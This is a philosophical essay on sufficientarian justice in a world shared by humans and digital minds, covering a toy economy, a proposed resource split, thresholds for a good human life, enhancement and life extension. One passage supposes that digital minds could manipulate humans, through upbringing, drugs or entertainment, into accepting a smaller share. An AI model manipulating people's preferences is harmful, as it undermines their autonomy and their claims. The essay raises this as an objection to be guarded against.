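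The choice between ten people and one matters most in a world of digital minds, since the ten could be ten trillion. In a contest over resources, their number matters less than it seems to, because one unit produces ten levels of well-being among the digital minds of the toy economy whether one of them gets it or a million share it. By contrast, when a safety rule slows every digital mind slightly to protect a few humans, the total loss grows with each mind that exists, and in a large enough population it will exceed any finite weight we put on the humans' safety. Knight thinks we already accept such trade-offs. In his example, an airport replaces a shabby terminal so that ten million passengers a year have shorter queues and nicer surroundings, although a handful of construction workers will probably suffer serious injuries.

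Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, asks what would happen if a society made every such decision the other way. He assumes that it can give all healthy people enough income. He also assumes that it can't prevent every illness, accident and crime that leaves someone with too little, even by spending everything it has, but that spending more will always prevent some of them. Then lowering the speed limit by one mile an hour delays drivers only slightly and saves somebody from death or serious injury, so the society must do it. The same reasoning applies to each further mile an hour. Even the chocolate in Crisp's example must be given up, because somebody will get hurt transporting it. All spending above the threshold is diverted to harder and harder cases below it, so the minimum becomes a maximum that nobody may exceed.

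Widerquist aims this criticism at the negative thesis, but he defines that thesis broadly enough to include the claim that small benefits to the well-off never outweigh a significant benefit to the badly off. That claim, which is close to lexical priority, causes the problem. He argues that adding a second, higher threshold above which benefits stop mattering doesn't help much, because the higher threshold then becomes the maximum.

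If Widerquist is right, a human share of 0.01% might have to increase. Suppose one human has a rare disease that a vast research programme might cure. Lexical priority would require the digital minds to supply the resources from their surplus, however much they lost. Perhaps a very advanced civilization would have no incurable diseases, in which case Widerquist's assumption would fail for humans. Digital minds would still have hard cases, because hardware breaks and one more backup always makes it slightly less likely that a mind is lost. If losing a mind counts as leaving it with too little, the digital minds' 99.99% would go to backups until nobody had more than enough.

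### Minds that copy themselves

Widerquist's hard cases absorb the surplus because each one needs more resources than the last. If copying digital minds takes few resources, easy cases could also absorb it through sheer numbers. If the toy economy began with one digital mind and the number doubled every day, the economy would stop having enough for everyone on the twenty-fourth day. Making it a thousand times richer would delay this by only ten days.

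Under lexical priority, copying would also be a way to claim resources. Suppose all the humans and 5 million digital minds have enough, and some of the digital minds make 4,999,000 copies that have nothing. The copies' claims come before any further benefit to anyone who has enough, so the copies get the whole surplus of 499,900 units. Every human still has enough at this point. With one more copy, there would no longer be enough for everyone, and under most of the rankings in the table the humans would start to lose resources.

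Knight's case of the saints and sinners applies with more force here. The minds that kept their numbers down would lose resources to those that didn't, and lexical priority gives their objection no weight. Each copy remembers deciding to make copies, but it didn't exist when the decision was made, and it isn't obvious that remembering a choice is enough to make it responsible for being poor.

The most direct reply is to limit copying. A society could require anyone who makes a mind to provide for it, so that a digital mind with 0.3 units could make two copies and no more. Critical-level rankings support such a rule, because on those rankings it is always bad to add an individual who will have too little. The rule has to be enforced by preventing forbidden copies from being made, because once a copy exists, it needs as much as any other mind, and a sufficientarian can't let it go without to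 deter others.

### Counting groups

Another reply is to stop each new mind from adding to the claims of digital minds as a whole. Group prioritarianism does this by giving priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. It adds up the well-being of all humans and of all digital minds separately, applies a function such as the square root to each total, and ranks outcomes by the sum of the results. A gain to a group therefore counts for less when the group already has more well-being.

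With the square root, if digital minds are k times as efficient as humans, the best human share is 1/(1 + k). For k = 1,000 that is about 0.1%, and for k = 10,000 it is almost exactly the 0.01% of policy (C). This is one of the few principles that lead to the split without assuming how many digital minds there are. But it doesn't rely on anyone having enough, and the result depends heavily on the function. With a logarithm instead, humans get half of everything, however efficient the digital minds are.

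In the toy economy k is 10, so the square root gives the humans about 9%, or 909 units each. With 5 million digital minds, everyone still has enough. With 20 million, the humans would keep 909 times what they need while almost 11 million digital minds would not have enough, which no sufficientarian could accept. On this view, copying digital minds doesn't reduce human resources, but only because the copies' needs hardly count.

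Defenders of the view also have to define a group. If digital minds came in nine kinds and each counted as a group, humans' share would fall from 9% to about 1%. Defenders can reply that only differences that explain large gaps in well-being define a morally relevant group. That rules out arbitrary groups, such as people with the same number of hairs, but nine designs of digital mind with very different lives might well qualify.

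### Weighted priority

Knight recommends that sufficientarians give up lexical priority and weigh sufficiency against total benefit, the claims of the worse off, and responsibility. Widerquist similarly concludes that small benefits above the threshold must have some weight. This deals with the hard cases. Suppose a gain below the threshold counts 100 times as much as an equal gain above it, and digital minds that have enough gain ten levels from each unit of resources. Treating a sick human is then worthwhile as long as each unit raises the human by more than a tenth of a level. If treatment achieves less than that, the disease goes untreated and the surplus remains available to the digital minds.

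But the extra weight on benefits below the threshold still protects humans only if it exceeds the digital minds' advantage in efficiency, and raising it brings back Knight's objection. In his example, benefits below a threshold of 100 count 101 times as much as those above it. Two people at 100 still rank above one at 200 and one at 99, by 20,200 points to 20,199. Anyone who finds that absurd thinks that a gain of 100 levels above the threshold can outweigh one level below it. The same trade arises between a starving human and a super-beneficiary more than 100 times as efficient. The best answer is probably that the person at 99 barely falls short of enough while the human has nothing, so the weight should be much greater for deep shortfalls than for shallow ones.

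Giving extra weight to those below the threshold doesn't protect humans if digital minds can be copied. Copies with nothing are below the threshold, like a starving human, and each unit of resources still does ten times as much for them as for the human. When resources are scarce, protecting humans therefore requires a limit on the number of copies or a reason to think that human deprivation is far worse.

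### What would be enough for a digital mind?

Every calculation so far depends on the figure of 0.1 units, and nobody knows what a digital mind needs. It may not even make sense to measure its threshold in felt well-being. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could be a person without being sentient if it had John Rawls's two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. They don't think current systems have these powers. A future system that did would have valid claims on society, but it would need computing power and energy instead of food and shelter.

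How much computing power is enough for a mind depends on what we compare it with. If being stored safely until there is room to run is enough, then all 20 million minds in the toy economy could have enough using almost no resources, and there would be no scarcity. But it seems strange to call a mind well provided for when nothing ever happens to it. Running at the speed of a human brain is a more natural standard, and we could suppose that this takes 0.1 units. But if most other minds ran a thousand times faster, a mind at human speed couldn't follow a conversation or hold a job. If keeping up took a thousand times the resources, each mind would need 100 units, and the economy could support only 9,999 of them beside the humans.

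Designers can also choose what a digital mind needs. They could build minds that are content with very little, which the headcount rule would serve first, or minds that need a thousand units to avoid misery. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* defends larger incomes for humans by pointing out that many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, and that few people consider this unfair. The comparison is good, but it supports digital minds with large needs just as well. A sufficientarian who objects to such minds would have to oppose them before anyone builds them, as with copying.

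It is also unclear who has the claim. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect that artificial persons could split into many duplicates at minimal cost, limited only by computing power, and merge again. If a mind splits into a thousand copies for an afternoon's work and merges by evening, it would be odd to owe it a thousand shares. Bossert and colleagues measure well-being over a lifetime, which suggests giving claims to continuing lives rather than to every temporary branch. A branch that stays separate for years would presumably have its own claim, but any cut-off between an afternoon and several years looks arbitrary.

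### Existing minds and possible ones

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar separate what we would owe to existing artificial persons from whether we should create them. They argue that we can't choose whether to respect beings that share the properties that make us worthy of respect, but we can choose whether to create such beings. A duty to share resources with digital minds begins only once they exist. Until then, 100 humans who keep all 1,000,000 units leave nobody with too little, so policy (A) is acceptable to a sufficientarian.

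A total utilitarian would say the humans ought to create the digital minds, because 99.99% of resources could produce so much well-being. Shulman and Bostrom resist the reply that creating happy beings is morally neutral. They object that strict person-affecting views, on which an act can be good only if it is better for somebody, give us no reason to protect future people from climate change. The Forum post answers that one can care how well future people fare, whoever they turn out to be, and still see no reason to add more of them.

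Sufficientarians can treat creating a new mind as an improvement or as neutral. The critical-level rankings count a new mind above the critical level as an improvement, but only as a tie-breaker, so creating it can never justify leaving anyone else with too little. Someone who thinks creation is neutral can drop the tie-breaker. On both views, it is safer to argue about the number of minds than about the shares. A toy economy with 9,999,000 digital minds can give everyone enough in theory, but it has nothing in reserve, so the first broken machine or sick human will leave someone with too little.

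## Philosophical accounts of where the threshold for a good human life lies

Each human in the toy economy needs 1 unit to have enough, but the kind of life this represents is still undescribed. Philosophers have proposed standards that run from staying alive to being satisfied with one's life as a whole. These can be ranked only roughly from low to high because they measure different things. A monk, for example, may be satisfied with his life while eating less than a doctor would advise. If the humans' 0.01% is an enormous fortune, as Shulman and Bostrom suppose, it would easily meet some of these standards, but others depend partly on things that no transfer of resources can provide.

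### Basic needs and tolerable lives

Basic needs are the things every human requires, whatever else they want. Davies (2023), in *What Do ‘Humans’ Need?*, distinguishes needs for subsistence, such as calories and oxygen, from higher-level needs for avoiding serious harm, which may include taking part in social life. Needs are appealing as a standard because they are universal, so nobody can dismiss them as someone else's peculiar taste. A fortune would cover food, shelter and medicine many times over, but it wouldn't guarantee a social life, which depends on other people wanting to take part.

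Bare subsistence is plainly too low a threshold for a good human life. Davies objects that it treats everyone whose survival is secure alike and counts everything else in life as luxury. By that standard, a well-fed prisoner would have enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* sets a higher threshold, the resources that enable a person to lead a "minimally decent life" in the circumstances of their society.

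Davies proposes a different low threshold, which depends on how a life feels to the person living it. A life is tolerable if that person doesn't find its burdens crushing. People carry on through extraordinary suffering, so carrying on doesn't prove that a life is tolerable. The signs of an intolerable life are that it grinds someone down, makes them wonder whether living is worth it, or stops them doing things they used to value. The idea also appears in medical ethics, where the Nuffield Council on Bioethics has asked whether further treatment would put an intolerable burden on a critically ill baby. People whose lives are intolerable have an especially urgent claim to more, though people with tolerable lives can still have claims too.

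Resources can end most pain, hunger and homelessness. They may do less for someone who finds being superfluous in a world run by digital minds crushing. This reaction isn't inevitable, since many retired people live happily without a job. But if it were common, giving humans a larger share of resources might not relieve it.

### A minimally good life

Hassoun (2021), in *Sufficiency and the Minimally Good Life*, argues that sufficientarians have few well-developed accounts of the threshold, and that the existing ones give policymakers too little guidance. Hassoun proposes a procedure for judging lives. On the website of the research project Happiness and Well-Being, Hassoun writes that people need an adequate range of the conditions for securing such things as relationships, pleasures, knowledge and meaningful pursuits. To decide how much is enough, a reasonable and caring person asks what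 is the least that anyone could justifiably aspire to. One way to start is to ask what a newborn baby, about whom we know very little, will need.

Davies describes a test that Hassoun uses, under which you shouldn't regard another person's life as minimally good if you wouldn't be content with it. The judge has to imagine being that person, with their history and character, and not just being in their circumstances. This requirement becomes very important if digital minds are the judges. A mind used to a thousand subjective years per calendar year might find any human life unbearably short, much as few humans would be content to live as a dog. No human life would pass the test unless that mind could imagine caring about the things humans care about.

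Money can buy many of these conditions, including education, leisure and healthcare, but it can't buy real friends or make a pursuit meaningful. The news site YubaNet, reporting on Hassoun's 2024 book *A Minimally Good Life*, says people may need things they think they don't need, so humans could say they have enough and be wrong.

### Freedom from duress

Axelsen and Nielsen (2015) set a more demanding standard in *Freedom from Duress*. They hold that people have enough when nothing puts them under significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of human life, which include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedom. Pressure is significant if it would hold back any normal human in the same situation. Only the opportunity matters, so a person who turns down an education that is really open to them still has enough.

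To show why some areas count and others don't, Axelsen and Nielsen compare two societies with the same overall welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has enough health, education, respect and political freedom. In Squandaria, many people lack some of these, but excellent facilities for counting blades of grass exactly make up for the lost welfare. They think Succeedia is clearly better. Anyone can see why a person needs health, but nobody owes anyone the chance to count grass. A future in which digital minds kept humans very well entertained but shut them out of everything important would resemble Squandaria.

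Each area has its own threshold, and a surplus in one doesn't make up for a shortage in another. Axelsen and Nielsen use this to answer a case of Temkin's, in which two people with plenty apply for a job and one faces discrimination because of race or religion. Temkin thinks this is unjust even though both have enough. Axelsen and Nielsen reply that the victim doesn't have enough, because discrimination undermines social standing, which money can't replace.

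Political influence is a harder case for the split, because how much one person has depends on how much others have. Suppose aristocrats get two votes each and everyone else keeps one. The commoners have as many votes as before but less say, and the law now marks them as inferior, so on this account they no longer have enough. If great wealth buys influence in a similar way, humans with 0.01% of resources may have too little *because* digital minds have 99.99%. Making everybody a million times richer won't help, though laws that keep wealth out of politics might. Equal votes would stop the law from marking humans as inferior, but humans would still have the disadvantage of being a small minority.

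*Defending Sufficientarianism* (2017) revises the account by sorting capabilities into two bundles, one for basic needs and one for people's fundamental interests as social beings, so that one bundle can take some priority over the other. A small human share of resources would meet basic needs well but might serve social interests badly. The two bundles may be hard to separate, though. Nielsen and Axelsen (2017) stress in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* that central capabilities are connected in practice. Humans without political influence, for example, might not keep their hospitals and homes for long if digital minds found another use for the resources.

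### Central capabilities and equal citizenship

Martha Nussbaum drew up the best-known list of capabilities that everyone should have to at least a threshold level. Its ten entries include life, bodily health, imagination, ties to other people, play, and control over one's political and material environment. Governments can secure them in different ways in different cultures, but more of one can't make up for a lack of another. Nussbaum includes each capability because, she argues, a life without it would fall short of human dignity.

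In the 1999 article *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson starts from how people treat each other and argues that the aim of equality is to end oppression. Anderson argues that people have a claim to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and take part in society as equals. These are the capabilities to function as a human being, as a participant in economic cooperation and as a citizen of a democracy.

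Rich humans could easily afford health, leisure and most of the other personal items on Nussbaum's list. Control over the political environment is harder to secure, for the same reasons that freedom from duress is. Anderson's standard also includes useful work. If digital minds do every job better and with fewer resources, a human can draw an income from the economy but may have nothing to contribute to it. Someone could pay humans to do unnecessary jobs, but most of them would probably realize that their work wasn't needed. A defender of the split could answer that bringing up children and looking after friends are contributions too, at least to other humans. That answer seems good enough if humans live in their own society beside the digital minds, but it is much less convincing if everyone belongs to a single society of equals.

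### Sufficient autonomy

Shields sets a threshold for autonomy, which means living by one's own authentic judgments. According to Huseby, Shields thinks a person has enough autonomy when they are well informed, can give reasons for their views, and are disposed to discuss them in public. Mills (2017) traces Shields's argument to Rawls's view that we all have an interest in living under social conditions that secure our freedom and equality.

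A person can be well informed without knowing everything. In Shields's example, a house buyer who doesn't know how risky a purchase is can still choose freely if they know how to find out from a surveyor. So humans wouldn't need to understand the digital minds' technology if they could get reliable advice about it. But their adviser might be a digital mind with an interest in what they choose.

Huseby objects that the level remains unclear. Severely oppressed people with very few options may be autonomous enough for us to respect their wish for more autonomy, but justice surely requires more than that. He also notes that someone could meet all three of Shields's conditions without having any options. Under the split, humans could be well informed, articulate and keen to debate while digital minds made every decision about their future. Money for schools, libraries and advisers doesn't give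 humans a say in those decisions.

### Frankfurt's contentment

Frankfurt wrote that a person has enough money if they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than they have. They may have no serious unhappiness to relieve, or they may be unhappy, perhaps because of a failed marriage, in a way that more money wouldn't significantly relieve. Either way, they take no active interest in getting more. They might still enjoy a larger income if it came, but they don't arrange their life around it or feel that anything important is missing. Davies notes that Frankfurt explicitly rejected tolerability as the standard.

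In a similar example from Davies, a person who grew up vegetarian may be quite satisfied with vegetables while knowing that they would enjoy meat even more. Frankfurt thought people could also be satisfied with the amount of satisfaction they already have. Mulligan (2015), in *On Harry Frankfurt’s “Equality as a Moral Ideal”*, recalls Frankfurt's example of a man who deeply and happily loves a worthy woman. Even if the man might have done better, we don't usually criticize him for it.

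Many people would call this attitude irrational. It makes sense to stop looking for a better flat because looking takes time, but Frankfurt's contented person stops seeking more without weighing whether the search is worthwhile. Davies explains that such weighing would give us a poor threshold. If people settle for what they have only because seeking more is too risky or burdensome, society could sometimes reduce the risk or burden. So if humans accept 0.01% of resources because the digital minds would never concede more, their acceptance doesn't show that they have enough.

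If humans could be content in Frankfurt's sense, the gap between them and digital minds would be much less troubling. Mulligan imagines Sophie, who has exactly as much of some good as she planned to get and is content until she learns that Bill has more. Nothing in her life has got worse, and Bill may have bigger plans and be further from fulfilling them. A super-beneficiary is an extreme version of Bill. According to a review of *On Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankfurt separated having less than others from what the difference may suggest about whether they respect you. A human could therefore be content with how much money they have and still object to being disrespected.

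Because Frankfurt's test concerns money, passing it doesn't make a life good. Someone with a comfortable salary and a broken heart has enough money but is still miserable. The same would be true of humans who despaired because their species no longer mattered, provided that a bigger share wouldn't cheer them up. A small share can meet this standard fairly easily, partly because the standard leaves out problems that money can't fix. Huseby's version of contentment covers more. Davies reports that it requires people to be satisfied with the overall quality of their lives. By that standard, the despairing humans don't have enough, and giving them more resources wouldn't change that.

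### Contentment for bad reasons

People can meet Frankfurt's definition of having enough through either *actual* contentment, which is a state of mind, or *reasonable* contentment, which depends on whether they have good reason to be content, whatever they feel. People with adaptive preferences can be content without good reason, because they have got used to a bad situation and stopped wanting anything better. People who have never had political rights, for example, may not miss them, and a purely psychological threshold would then count them as having enough.

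If the threshold depends on contentment, digital minds that wanted to keep the human share small could make humans want less, through upbringing, drugs or endless entertainment. This might take far fewer resources than making their lives better. Huseby partly prevents this by requiring people to be content for good reasons, which, Davies notes, rules out manipulation. But expectations can also sink over a few generations without manipulation.

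Adaptation isn't always bad. Davies points out that people who become disabled often reflect on their new situation and find other things to value, and that something would be badly wrong if nobody ever adjusted to change. Humans who get used to no longer being the cleverest beings might be doing the same. It probably matters whether they know what they have given up and would still endorse their lives after thinking it over. Shields's conditions for autonomy are a useful check on this, so a plausible contentment standard may need to be combined with a more objective one. Davies similarly accepts that people who are capable of autonomy need both autonomy and a tolerable life to have enough.

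Some preferences also take too many resources to satisfy. Someone might claim to find life intolerable without three or four foreign holidays a year, or with the heating below 30°C. Davies gives people a stronger claim when their preferences are harder to change, and no claim based on a desire for power over others. Humans can't train themselves out of needing food, so their claim to it stands. A human who couldn't bear to live in a world that humans don't dominate would have no claim on that ground, although wishing not to *be* dominated is much more reasonable.

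### Too low or too high

All these accounts face Benbaji's objection to Crisp that a low threshold ignores too much, while a high one makes priority for everyone below it too demanding. Axelsen and Nielsen think a threshold set at basic needs is too low, because meeting those needs frees people to survive but not to succeed. If the threshold is high, even a comfortable but mildly discontented professor could fall below it and receive priority, though nobody thinks the professor's situation is an emergency.

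Davies, like Huseby, therefore uses two lines. Claims are most urgent below tolerability, and they weaken or end at contentment. This is sensible among humans, but it protects them less when they share resources with super-beneficiaries. Suppose only claims below the tolerable level have strict priority, and equal gains between the two lines count equally for everyone. In the toy economy, each unit of resources does ten times as much for a digital mind as for a human, so no human will get more than a tolerable life until every digital mind is content. Humans can avoid this only if claims have strong priority up to contentment or the world is rich enough to make everyone content.

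### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Critics also object that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Two people may be almost equally well off but get very different treatment because one is just above the line and the other just below. Davies answers by looking for points where a small change in circumstances makes a large moral difference. Going from an unbearable life to a barely bearable one is such a change, and so is becoming content. Both often happen gradually, however, so this answer explains why a line belongs in a certain region better than it fixes the line's exact position.

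Timmer doesn't think sufficientarians need to say exactly where the threshold lies. There is no precise moment when day becomes night, but day and night are still different. In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* (2021), he adds that it is often enough to know which range somebody is in. After the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, nobody needed an exact definition of basic needs to see that many people couldn't meet theirs. Some thresholds also have a non-arbitrary basis in satiable reasons, which are reasons that can be fully met, such as the need to be well nourished.

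Timmer also distinguishes natural thresholds from political ones. A natural threshold, like actual contentment, is a fact for researchers to discover. A political threshold, like reasonable contentment, is part of the most plausible account of what people owe each other. A society can set the exact level of a political threshold by a fair democratic procedure, as long as people can challenge the result. If it is unclear whether someone has enough, the society could treat them as if they don't.

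These replies are more useful for a welfare state than for the split. The tsunami's victims were below any sensible threshold, but it's hard to say whether a healthy, wealthy and powerless human has enough, and a more precise threshold wouldn't settle it. A democratic procedure would give digital minds most of the votes on how much humans need. Treating doubtful cases as below the threshold is more promising, since there are few humans and raising their minimum would take few resources. But digital minds could ask for the same benefit of the doubt, and the toy economy doesn't have enough resources to double everyone's threshold.

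### Minimums and flourishing

The case for the split depends on humans doing extremely well, and Bostrom and Shulman want at least a fantastically good life for everybody. None of these accounts requires a life that good. Those based on basic needs, tolerability or the minimally good life set minimums by design. Axelsen and Nielsen aim at successful lives, but describe the opportunities on their list as necessary for success, not sufficient. Nussbaum's threshold marks a life with dignity, Anderson's marks equal standing, and Shields's marks the ability to choose for oneself. People can have all of these and still choose badly or be unlucky. Someone who has enough money in Frankfurt's sense may be miserable. Huseby's standard comes closest to flourishing, since it requires people to be satisfied with their lives as a whole and to have good reason to be, but many people with ordinary lives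 could meet it.

A defender of the split therefore can't take the required threshold straight from this literature. They could say that humans with an enormous fortune would live far above all these minimums, which may well be true of material goods. But then humans' fantastically good lives would depend on the size of the fortune, and sufficientarian principles wouldn't protect the excess. If digital minds later cut the human share to a tenth of its size, and every human still met even the most demanding of these standards, someone who holds the negative thesis would have no objection. The same person might object strongly to the original split if it left humans rich but powerless, and the remedy could be something like a veto over decisions that affect humans, with their share kept at 0.01%.

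## Arguments that new possibilities raise the threshold

An enormous fortune would meet many standards for a good human life as things are now. But digital minds would change what people can do, what it takes to do it, and which harms anyone has to put up with. The threshold could then rise in three ways:

- The same capability comes to cost more. Everybody needs to get about, and where everybody drives, getting about takes a car.
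- More capabilities come to count as necessary. If most people remembered everything they read, an ordinary memory might start to look like a deprivation.
- A harm that nobody could prevent becomes curable. Death from an infection is a different kind of complaint once there is a medicine for it.

### Linen shirts and fast courts

In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith distinguishes luxuries from necessities, which he says include whatever custom makes it "indecent for creditable people, even of the lowest order, to be without". He supposed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but in most of Europe in his day, he wrote, a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt.

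The economist Amartya Sen, in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), used this passage in a dispute with the sociologist Peter Townsend, who held that poverty is entirely relative. Sen replied that poverty is absolute in capabilities but often relative in commodities. Smith's labourer wants to avoid shame altogether, not just to be less ashamed than his neighbours. That aim stays the same across societies, but the goods needed to achieve it vary. Similarly, a British child may need a television to follow school lessons when a Tanzanian child doesn't. In a rich country, a family without a car may be stranded because so many others have cars that bus service is poor.

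Sen thought that the resources needed for nourishment vary fairly little between societies, whereas those needed for self-respect or taking part in community life vary enormously and usually rise with prosperity. But needs don't automatically adjust to what a society has. When famine struck the Netherlands in the winter of 1944–45, people's needs didn't shrink as they became poorer, though a purely relative measure of poverty could miss such a famine because everyone became poorer together.

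Townsend argues in *Conceptualising Poverty* that needs arise from people's roles as parents, friends, neighbours and citizens, so nobody can define them apart from what a society expects. His 1985 reply to Sen added that society, and especially the state, "manufactures" needs while it allocates the resources to meet them. In *Necessities Laid Bare*, Dunn (2023) takes this to imply that new needs cancel out any gain that everyone shares. Dunn traces the idea to Wilhelm Schulz, whom Marx quoted. In Schulz's example, output per head grows by a third over ten years while a worker's wage stays the same. Schulz concludes that the worker has become a third poorer, though Dunn suggests he meant a quarter. Dunn doesn't think Smith belongs in this tradition, because Smith left sugar, tea and ale off his list of necessities and believed that economic growth helps the poorest.

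Yamamori thinks that the exchange ended in a misunderstanding. That seems right, because Townsend could have accepted most of Sen's argument by holding that the resources people need are relative but the capabilities they need are not. They would still disagree about how fast needs for resources grow. The share that humans need can fall if those needs grow more slowly than average income, as Smith's list suggests, but not if they grow in step with it, which Townsend thought was the best available assumption.

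Digital minds could greatly increase the resources humans need to keep their ordinary capabilities. If digital minds ran courts, markets and hospitals at a thousand times human speed, a human who wanted to challenge a decision would need an assistant that could keep up. In the toy economy, each human needs 1 unit of resources, and an assistant that uses as many resources as a digital mind at human speed adds 0.1 units. One that runs a thousand times faster might add 100 units. That would raise the humans' minimum from 0.01% of resources to about 1%, even though the extra resources would give them no new abilities.

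Shame might not raise the human threshold, because digital minds might not expect humans to have what they expect of each other, just as nobody thinks it indecent for a cat to go without shoes. But people might find it humiliating to be excused from a standard because nobody thinks they could meet it. Peacock argues that Sen's view makes room for the "affluent poor", people who have plenty of money but still can't take part in community life. Whether rich humans would be poor in this sense depends on which community we compare them with. Humans who live mostly among other humans could have a full social life on terms they set themselves.

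### Enhancement and the list of necessary capabilities

Human enhancement means using technology to raise capacities that aren't injured or impaired. It could add to what people need, but many apparent additions are like the linen shirt, needed only because other people have them. If applicants with enhanced memories get all the jobs, an unenhanced person needs a better memory to earn a living, but wouldn't need it if they could earn a living some other way. An enhancement adds to the list of necessary capabilities only if people without it lack something important even when they don't have to keep up with anyone.

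*Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow 2015) shows how much of the pressure comes from keeping up. Sparrow assumes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so they look clunky after five years and embarrassing after ten. People could replace an exoskeleton, but other enhancements would be hard or impossible to update. Parents can select an embryo only once, a neural implant may work only in a brain that is still developing, and surgery leaves scar tissue. Each generation would then be ahead of everyone else for a few years and fall behind for the rest of their lives. Sparrow estimates that the period when people are at their peak relative to others, now perhaps 20 to 30 years, would shrink to two or three.

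This could happen even if people wanted enhancements for their own sake. A better memory is good to have whether or not others have one, but people who have one will still lose out to younger people with better memories. Sparrow concludes that it might be rational to prefer a ban on enhancements that nobody can update. The state could instead fund enhancements, but only those that people can update, and it would have to pay to update the whole population every few years. A threshold that included up-to-date enhancements would therefore keep adding costs, even if it never required more than staying level.

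Sparrow's later article *Yesterday's Child* (2019) applies the argument to gene editing. In reply, *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* points out that the argument depends on fast progress. It also assumes that people go on competing for income and position. The split would weaken that assumption, because humans would receive their share whether or not anybody wanted to hire them.

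A guaranteed income wouldn't prevent exclusion, though. In Sparrow's example, adults can't enjoy a game of bridge if a young child joins in. They have a legitimate reason to leave the child out, and digital minds might have equally good reasons to leave humans out of many joint projects. But humans could still play bridge with each other. An unenhanced person among enhanced people is worse off than unenhanced humans beside digital minds, because they lose a suitable partner each time a friend gets enhanced. The last unenhanced human would lack the company they need, even though their own abilities hadn't declined.

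That leaves the possibility that greater capacities are simply part of a good life. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose work Blackford (2021) discusses in *Destiny and Desire*, argues against this. He approves of moderate enhancement, which takes people to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that. His reference points include Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's running and the longevity of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Agar thinks that if we fully understood what radical enhancement involves, we would prefer to stay roughly as we are. In *Humanity's End*, he defends species-relativism, the view that experiences that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.

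If Agar is right, a human who can't think a thousand times faster isn't missing anything that a good human life requires. On his view, the threshold can still rise within the human range. If it became easy to give everyone an excellent memory, people with poor memories might have a new complaint.

Others don't see why the human range should be the limit. Blackford quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who asks why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Blackford points out that radically enhanced people would judge their enhancements by values that the enhancements had helped to form. So we can't infer from their satisfaction that we lack something now, or from our reluctance that they made a mistake. Blackford thinks we may have to decide by our present values, and favours going step by step. This gives some support to using Agar's range as a starting point for setting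 a minimum, because almost everybody now considers pain and confusion bad, but far fewer people regard an ordinary human intellect as a deprivation.

### Death at 85

Suppose a treatment halts ageing for as long as a person keeps taking it. If we treat all the units in the toy economy as yearly income, the treatment costs half a unit per person per year. A woman who can't get it dies of old age at 85, after a good life. Before the treatment existed, few people would have said that someone with her life had too little.

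On an account based on needs, she probably does now. People need to stay alive, and a diabetic needed insulin just as much before anyone could make it. Sen says the same about deprivation that a society has no feasible way to end: "Inescapable poverty is still poverty." On this reading, the treatment doesn't raise the threshold. Everyone who died of old age was below it, and the treatment only gives the woman a claim that others can meet.

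That is an odd conclusion about all of human history. A defender of needs could avoid this conclusion by counting only what a normally functioning human body requires, but then it matters whether ageing is a disease. Blackford reports that the disease view is becoming more popular in biomedical science, although most participants in the enhancement debate treat life extension as enhancement. But the label seems a poor reason to let someone die. Doctors treat heart failure in 85-year-olds without first deciding whether it is normal at that age.

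Accounts based on capabilities can also make her death a shortfall, though perhaps not immediately. Sen's examples of basic capabilities include being able "to escape avoidable disease", and what is avoidable depends on medicine. If ageing counts as a disease, her shortfall begins when the treatment becomes available. Martha Nussbaum's list includes being able to live a human life of normal length. If "normal" means typical, a death at 85 becomes a shortfall only when most people live much longer, but if it means what was normal before the treatment, such a death never becomes one. A threshold confined to Agar's human range would stop rising at about 122 years, the age Calment reached.

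On Frankfurt's contentment standard, unhappiness doesn't count as a shortage of money unless more money would significantly relieve it. Once the treatment is for sale, money can relieve a dread of dying that no amount of money could relieve before. A woman who dreads death and can't afford the treatment therefore no longer has enough money, even if she feels the same as she did before, while a woman who is reasonably content to die at 85 still has enough. On Huseby's version, which requires satisfaction with life as a whole, serious dread could put someone below the threshold even before the treatment existed, and the treatment would make it possible to lift them above it.

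The humans in the toy economy have exactly 1 unit each under the split, which isn't enough for the treatment. Providing it to all of them takes 50 units a year, which raises the human share from 0.01% to 0.015% and uses about a ten-thousandth of the digital minds' surplus.

The birth rate affects humans' total needs more than the amount of resources each person needs. A steady population of 100 people who live to 85 has about 1.2 births a year. Suppose ageing stops and other causes kill one person in a thousand each year, so people live 1,000 years on average. If births continue at the old rate, the population eventually grows to almost 1,200. At 1.5 units each, they need about 0.18% of resources, nearly eighteen times the original share. To stay at 100, they would have to cut births to about one every ten years. It would be awkward for humans to demand limits on copying among digital minds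 while refusing any limit on their own growth.

A treatment that needed a great many resources would bring back Widerquist's problem of hard cases. One that needed 4,999 units per person per year would use up the digital minds' entire surplus, and lexical priority for the threshold would require them to give that surplus up.

### The case for a fixed threshold

Imagine two women who each live to 85 and have exactly the same experiences, friendships and achievements. One dies in 1990, before anybody can halt ageing, and the other in 2190, when a treatment exists but she can't get it. It is hard to believe the second woman's life was worse. A life doesn't get worse merely because a better one becomes possible, so if the first woman's life was good enough, the second woman's was too.

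Frankfurt's contented person fits this argument well, since they can judge their own life without looking at anyone else's. Sen also denies that falling behind others is enough to make someone poor, and he calls it absurd to describe a man as poor because he can buy only one Cadillac a day while others in his community can buy two. A human whose life is excellent by human standards could similarly say that lacking the pleasures of super-beneficiaries does not make them badly off.

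This is a strong argument against raising the threshold every time some other mind becomes better off. It works less well against the ageing example, because the woman who dies in 2190 doesn't need to compare herself with anyone, and may not even know anyone who takes the treatment. She complains that others could have saved her at little cost and didn't. That complaint can be justified even if her life was as good as that of the woman who died in 1990.

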